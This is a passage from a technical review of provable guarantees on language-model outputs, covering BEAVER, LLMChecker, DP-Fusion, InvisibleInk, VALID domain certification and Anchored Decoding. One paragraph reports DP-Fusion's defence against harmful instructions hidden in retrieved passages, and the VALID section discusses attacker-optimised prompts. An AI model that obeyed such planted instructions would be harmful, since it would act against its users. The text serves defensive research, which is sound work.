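BEAVER used fewer runs of the model than random sampling on all five. Random sampling must generate a full response each time, and a repeated response adds no information. On insecure code the advantage was smaller, and BEAVER left 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts undecided, depending on the model.

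BEAVER's limits are mostly practical. It needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. Responses in the experiments had at most 16 or 32 tokens, and the computation required grows with their length and variety. The intervals hold for sampling at a temperature of 1. They also assume the computed probabilities are exact, so they don't account for the rounding noise that Fu and colleagues measured.

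### What two intervals prove

Intervals for two prompts can prove that an edit shifts the output. Suppose the probability of answering "yes" is between 0.90 and 0.93 for the original prompt, and between 0.70 and 0.74 for a paraphrase. The probability must have fallen by at least 0.90 − 0.74 = 0.16, so the total variation is also at least 0.16. This bound has no sampling error, so it doesn't require a p-value.

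The intervals don't limit total variation from above. They show that the probability of "yes" fell by at most 0.93 − 0.70, or 0.23, but the probability of some other event, such as the response mentioning a doctor, could have changed more. The trees themselves contain enough information for an upper limit. For two distributions over responses,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = 1 - \sum_y \min\{P(y), Q(y)\}$$

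so every complete response that appears in both trees lowers the limit. If the smaller of its two probabilities adds up to 0.80 over all such responses, total variation is at most 0.20. This could work well for short answers. For longer text, two prompts may have few probable responses in common word for word, and the limit would stay close to 1.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses a similar tree to compare synonyms. Its method, LLMChecker, follows only the most likely tokens at each step and groups the rest into a single "other" state. A standard model checker then computes the probability of reaching given states in the tree. Gross and colleagues replaced "player" in the prompt "The player won because" with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" or "jock", and measured the probability that the next three tokens leaned towards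 men. It was noticeably higher for "athlete" and "champ" than for "contestant" and "jock".

The probabilities are exact for the shortened tree, not the full model. The tree in this experiment kept at most nine tokens per step, or fewer if those covered 95% of the probability. Even if the kept tokens cover 95% at every step, the "other" states can contain up to 14% of the probability after three steps. In a related test with "player", the measured probability for Gemma-2B was about 0.5%. Differences of that size don't prove a shift in the full model, because the missing 14% could cancel them. Gross and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and continuations of 2 to 10 tokens. For Mistral-7B, one query about five tokens took roughly 13 hours.

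### Model size and neighbourhood size

The methods that cover a whole neighbourhood and those that work on large, unmodified models are still different methods.

| Method | Largest language model tested | Prompts covered | What the proof limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | 145 million parameters | All, by embedding distance | Logits, but far too loosely at normal accuracy |
| Head certificate | GPT-2 small, one head at a time | Listed words or small changes to vectors | One head's output |
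| Masking or deletion | No limit in principle | All within $r$ edits | The averaged output |
| LLMChecker | 7 billion parameters | One | A property, in a shortened tree |
| BEAVER | 70 billion parameters | One | The probability of a property |

Applying BEAVER to every prompt in a neighbourhood would combine the advantages, but it is feasible only for the smallest neighbourhoods. Wadhwa and colleagues verified 300 prompts in under 25 minutes by running 32 at a time, or about five seconds per prompt. At that rate, checking the two million single-token edits of a 20-token prompt would take about four months on one graphics processor, or about a day on 100. Checking the roughly one trillion prompts within two edits would take about 160,000 years on one processor.

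Checking a random sample of the neighbourhood takes much less computation but gives a weaker result. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled their adversarial prompts this way and found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the email task were risky for every model. The same method could show that most small edits are harmless, but not that all are. Even if checking 300 randomly chosen edits with BEAVER revealed no large shift, the 95% confidence bound would still allow almost 20,000 exceptions among two million.

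## Guarantees built into the sampling of tokens

A developer who can't prove much about a network can still control how the decoder uses the network's probabilities. The usual approach is to compute a reference distribution that can't depend on some part of the prompt and keep the output distribution close to it. The proof involves only these two distributions, so it holds for a network of any size or design. Researchers developed these methods to protect private text, keep chatbots on topic and prevent copying, not to make models robust to rewording.

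### Rényi divergence and differential privacy

Rényi divergence compares two distributions by the ratios of their probabilities. Its order $\alpha$, a number above 1, determines how much the largest ratios count:

$$D_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\ln \sum_y Q(y)\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes KL divergence. As $\alpha$ approaches infinity, it depends only on the largest ratio. If $P$ gives two tokens 0.5 each and $Q$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51 nats for KL, 1.02 at order 2 and 1.61 (the logarithm of 5) at order infinity. The same bound is therefore stricter at a higher order, and at order infinity it limits how much more likely any event can become, however rare.

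Differential privacy limits how much one part of the input can change the output distribution. A random procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two inputs $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in the protected part, and any set of outputs $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

$\delta$ is a small extra allowance, typically one in a thousand or less. With $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no event can become more than 1.105 times as likely, and total variation is at most $\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$, or 0.05. With $\varepsilon = 10$, an event can become 22,000 times as likely, and total variation can reach 0.9999.

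Differential privacy is a robustness guarantee for inputs that differ only in a protected part, which was originally one person's record in a dataset. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes the common version for language models. A program puts each private text in its own prompt and runs all the prompts in parallel. It then combines their next-token distributions in a way that limits any one text's influence, draws a token, and appends it to every prompt.

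### DP-Fusion: mixing two distributions

Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, protect marked tokens within a single document, such as the names and dates in a court judgment. In the simplest version, each step of generation runs the model twice. One run sees the whole document and gives a distribution $p$. The other sees underscores in place of the marked tokens and gives the reference distribution $q$. The decoder then draws the next token from the mixture

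$$\lambda p + (1-\lambda) q$$

and appends it to both prompts. The program chooses the largest weight $\lambda$, up to 1, that keeps the Rényi divergence of order 2 between the mixture and $q$ under a set limit in both directions. Thareja and colleagues prove that the divergence of the mixture from $q$ never falls as $\lambda$ rises, and the program finds the weight by repeatedly halving the range of candidates.

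Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 without the marked text, and 0.5 each with it. The mixture moves $0.4\lambda$ of probability from the first token to the second, and its divergence from $q$ is

$$\ln\left(1 + (0.4\lambda)^2\left(\tfrac{1}{0.9} + \tfrac{1}{0.1}\right)\right) = \ln(1 + 1.78\lambda^2)$$

With a limit of 0.1, the largest weight is about 0.24, and the mixture gives the tokens probabilities of about 0.80 and 0.20. The divergence in the other direction is 0.06. The marked text would have shifted the distribution by a total variation of 0.40, and the mixture reduces this to 0.10. For any two distributions, a limit of 0.1 keeps the total variation from the reference under 0.17 for a single token.

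Mixing works badly when the reference gives an important token almost no probability. If the reference probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001 instead, the weight on the full-document distribution falls to 0.02, and the second token gets a probability of 0.011, although its probability given the full document is 0.5. *Optimal Domain-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) makes this objection to methods that mix with a fixed reference, because token distributions often have many near-zero entries.

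DP-Fusion can also set separate limits for several groups of marked tokens, such as names, dates and places. With $m$ groups, it needs $m+1$ runs per token, one for the reference and one for each group, and averages the resulting mixtures. The runs can happen in parallel, so they take little longer than a single run, but computation and memory grow with the number of groups.

### How the guarantee weakens with length

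Limits on Rényi divergence add up over tokens, as KL does under the chain rule. With one group, order 2 and a limit of $c$ per token, the theorem that Thareja and colleagues use gives for $n$ tokens

$$\varepsilon = 2cn + \ln(1/\delta)$$

They set $\delta$ to 0.001, so the last term is 6.9 even if the marked text has no effect at all. Total variation gives a clearer picture for short responses. The divergence over the whole response is at most $cn$, because the model's output without the marked tokens is exactly the reference. If $D$ is this total, total variation is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{e^{D}-1}$ when $D$ is below 0.69, and at most $1 - e^{-D}$ above that. For $c = 0.1$:

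| Tokens | $\varepsilon$ | Largest total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 26.9 | 0.99995 |
| 900 | 186.9 | 1.00 |

The guarantee is useful for a one-word answer but very weak for a paragraph. Using more groups lowers $\varepsilon$, since each group then affects only a fraction of the average. In the main experiments, which used several groups and up to 900 tokens, $\varepsilon$ ranged from 16 to 66. Even $\varepsilon = 16$ allows an event to become almost nine million times as likely.

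### Quality and measured privacy

Thareja and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B paraphrase 100 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which people had marked the private details. They simulated an attacker who sees the paraphrase and the rest of the document and has to pick the missing details from five candidates. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

They measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when the method gives the original text a higher probability. Perplexity was 1.03 when the model used the full document and 1.46 when it saw only a redacted version with the private details removed. DP-Fusion scored between 1.43 and 1.46, at most slightly better than redaction. The best earlier method with comparable privacy, which restricts the range of the logits and samples at a high temperature, did much worse, at 8.44.

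A multiple-choice test on excerpts from the judgments shows the same trade-off with looser limits. The model had to answer four-option questions from paraphrases produced by the version with one group.

| Source of the paraphrase | Questions answered correctly | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Full document | 98% | 62.7% |
| Marked details removed | 34% | 27.7% |
| DP-Fusion, limit 0.1 | 38% | 29.3% |
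| DP-Fusion, limit 5 | 60% | 45.7% |
| DP-Fusion, limit 10 | 85% | 56.3% |

The paraphrases become much more informative only at limits of 5 or 10 per token. At a limit of 5, a single token's distribution can shift by 0.993 in total variation, so the proof rules out almost nothing. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, that limit would have no effect, because the full shift has a divergence of only 1.02.

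Measured protection can be good even where the proven guarantee is weak. On medical case reports in which more than half of the text was private, paraphrases produced with a limit of 10 were nearly as similar to the originals as unprotected paraphrases were (0.83 against 0.84), and attacks succeeded in 17% of cases instead of 69%. But when the private details were removed altogether, the same attacks succeeded in only 12% of cases, which is worse than guessing. The attacks may therefore be poorly suited to this dataset and understate the risk.

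DP-Fusion also defended against instructions hidden in retrieved text. Thareja and colleagues added a harmful instruction to one of several passages and marked that passage. Without a defence, the model repeated the harmful phrase in 51.2% of cases. The rate fell to 0% with limits of up to 1 and to 12.8% with a limit of 10. The developer doesn't need to know which passage is harmful, because each source can be its own group.

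All of this depends on the marking, because a name that a program misses stays in the reference prompt and the guarantee doesn't cover it. The best of three automatic taggers missed 3.9% of people's names and did worse on codes such as case numbers. When Thareja and colleagues used it instead of the human labels, with a limit of 0.01, the attacks succeeded 38% of the time, up from about 27%.

### Limiting the logits instead

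Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, limit the influence of private text before the softmax function. Their task is to write new text that resembles a set of $B$ private texts, such as hospital discharge notes. They run the model once with each private text and once with none, and subtract the logits of the run without private text from those of each other run. They clip every difference to between $-C$ and $C$, average the differences over the $B$ texts, and add the result to the logits from the run without private text.

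Replacing one private text with an empty one can then change each logit by at most $C/B$. With $C = 1$ and eight texts, this is 0.125, and the $\tanh(d/2)$ bound on the softmax step limits the total variation shift in the next-token distribution to at most about 0.06 at a temperature of 1. Cutting off only the differences distorts the output much less than cutting off the logits themselves, because most of a model's logits reflect general knowledge of language, which is the same with and without the private text. An earlier method that cut off the logits themselves needed around 100 runs of the model per token to produce readable text. Vinod and colleagues report good text with less than four to eight times the computation of ordinary generation.

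At a temperature of 1, the KL divergence over $n$ tokens is at most $nC^2/(2B^2)$, so the bound still grows with the length of the output. In the example with eight texts, the bound is 0.08 nats for 10 tokens, which limits total variation to 0.20 by Pinsker's inequality. For 500 tokens it is 3.9 nats, which is too large for the inequality to limit total variation at all.

The private texts also helped only modestly. Vinod and colleagues used MAUVE, whose maximum score is 100%, to measure how closely generated discharge notes resembled real ones. Notes generated without private examples scored 68.6%. With $\varepsilon = 10$, their method scored about 71% to 74% using 8 to 16 runs per token, while the earlier method needed 64 to 128 runs to score 70% to 72%.

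### VALID: a guide that never sees the prompt

DP-Fusion and InvisibleInk protect against changes to chosen parts of the input. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on the probability of a particular unwanted response, such as tax advice from a medical chatbot. The limit holds for every possible prompt, including one that an attacker has optimised. They call this guarantee domain certification and their method VALID.

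VALID uses a small guide model $G$, trained only on text from the intended subject. The guide never sees the user's prompt, so no prompt can manipulate its probabilities. The main model $L$ writes a complete response $y$ of $N$ tokens to the prompt $x$, and VALID accepts it only if

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$$

where $k$ is a threshold that the developer chooses. If the response fails, the main model tries again, up to $T$ times in total, after which the system declines to answer. The probability that the whole system $M$ gives the response $y$ is then at most

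$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$$

VALID accepts $y$ only if $L(y \mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$, so each try produces and accepts $y$ with at most that probability. Since there are at most $T$ tries, the probability that VALID returns $y$ is at most $T \cdot 2^{kN}G(y)$.

Suppose a response has 20 tokens, with $k = 2$ and one try. The factor $2^{kN}$ is then $2^{40}$, or about $10^{12}$. If the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01, $G(y)$ is $10^{-40}$, and no prompt can make the system give this response with a probability above about $10^{-28}$. If the guide gives each token a probability of 0.25, $G(y)$ is $2^{-40}$ and the bound is 1, which is no restriction. The bound therefore restricts the system only when the guide's typical probability per token is below $2^{-k}$, and in that case it tightens as the response gets longer.

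With the same threshold and a guide probability of 0.01 per token, VALID accepts the response only if the main model's typical probability per token is at most 0.04. VALID therefore rejects the response when an attack makes the main model much more likely to write it, and the attacker can succeed only with a prompt under which the response stays unlikely.

### What certification costs

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, news about computer science, and medical questions. For the medical task, the main model was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. They set the threshold so that VALID rejected 10% of suitable responses. In all three tasks, the certified limit on the probability of a response was below $10^{-10}$ for at least 95% of the off-topic test responses. In the medical task, the median limit was about 24 orders of magnitude below the probability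 that Llama assigned to the same response after an ordinary prompt.

Scores fall as the limits get stricter. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, Llama scored 73.4% without VALID. The score fell to 66.7% when every off-topic response in the test set had to have a certified probability of at most $10^{-5}$, and to 47.7% when the limit was $10^{-10}$. These scores combine two tests: whether Llama chose the right option, and whether VALID accepted the reference answer written out in full. They don't measure the quality of answers the system generated.

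Allowing more tries recovers some suitable answers. If VALID rejects half of the main model's responses to a prompt, a single try leaves the user without an answer half of the time. With four tries, this falls to 6%, and the main model writes 1.9 responses on average. The certified limit becomes four times as high, but a limit of $10^{-10}$ would still rise to only $4 \times 10^{-10}$. The guide adds little computation because it is much smaller than the main model, but someone has to train it for each subject.

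The certificate limits the probability of each off-topic response separately. If $10^8$ off-topic responses each have a probability of up to $10^{-10}$, the system could still give one of them 1% of the time. Emde and colleagues note that adding up the limits over all off-topic responses is infeasible, and they report the worst case in a finite test set instead.

The guide also evaluates a response without its question. Emde and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which suits a question about tax returns but is terrible advice on how often to shower. They add that a small guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. VALID can therefore keep a medical chatbot from discussing taxes but can't be relied on to stop it from calling an unsafe medicine safe.

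### A limit for rare responses

A related method keeps a model close to a reference model that is also given the prompt. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) aims to limit copying by a strong model that may have memorised copyrighted books. At each step, the method combines the strong model's next-token distribution with that of a safe model trained only on openly licensed text, and keeps the result within a KL budget of the safe model. With a small safe model, generation was only about 1.1 times slower. The method removed up to 75% of the gap in measured copying between the strong and safe models, with little loss of fluency or factual accuracy.

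The certificate is weaker than these results because the budget grows with the response. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, proves that a budget of $K$ nats does not limit the probability of generating a text whose probability under the safe model is $e^{-K}$ or more. The usual setting in He et al., as Vijayavallabh describes it, is 3 nats per token, or 600 nats for 200 tokens. A typical protected passage of 50 tokens has a probability of about $e^{-160}$ under the safe model, so a 600-nat budget would allow the system to reproduce it every time.

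Vijayavallabh also analyses a rule whose budget doesn't grow with length. The safe model writes 64 complete responses, and any procedure can pick one. No response can then be more than 64 times as likely as under the safe model, which limits the protected passage to a probability of about $10^{-68}$. The draws take 21.8 times as much computation as anchored decoding, and the user gets only what the safe model can write.

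An event with a probability of $10^{-69}$ is still negligible after multiplying by 64, but for an event with a probability of 0.5 the same factor gives a bound above 1, which places no limit on it. Suppose the safe model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each. A rule that picks "yes" whenever one of the 64 draws contains it will almost always answer "yes", and the opposite rule will almost always answer "no". Both rules have the same certificate, so a limit of this kind can rule out rare responses without keeping common ones stable.

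### Why ordinary rewording falls outside these guarantees

VALID has the same limitation and can even make outputs less stable. Suppose that answers are one token long, $k = 2$, and there is one try. The guide gives "no" a probability of 0.20, so VALID accepts "no" only if the main model's probability for it is at most 0.80. It always accepts "yes". Now a paraphrase raises the main model's probability of "no" from 0.79 to 0.81:

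| Prompt | "No" | "Yes" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 0 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The total variation between the two prompts' output distributions is 0.02 for the main model but 0.81 for the system. The certificate holds for both prompts because it only requires the probability of "no" to be at most 0.80.

DP-Fusion's guarantee covers some rewordings. If two prompts differ only in a marked word, and both versions of the word have the same number of tokens, replacing the word with underscores gives both prompts the same reference prompt. With a limit of 0.1, each next-token distribution is within 0.17 of the same reference, so the two are within 0.34 of each other as long as the text so far is the same. But a typo often changes the number of tokens, which changes the number of underscores and therefore the reference. A paraphrase also changes words outside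 the marked part, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Marking the whole question would cover every paraphrase of the same length but leave the reference with no question. If the model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each without a question, a limit of 0.1 keeps both answers from rising above about 0.65, even when the right one is obvious. Masking most of a prompt has the same drawback. To stay useful, a sampler would need a reference that is the same for all paraphrases of a question but changes with the question's meaning, and none of these methods provides one.
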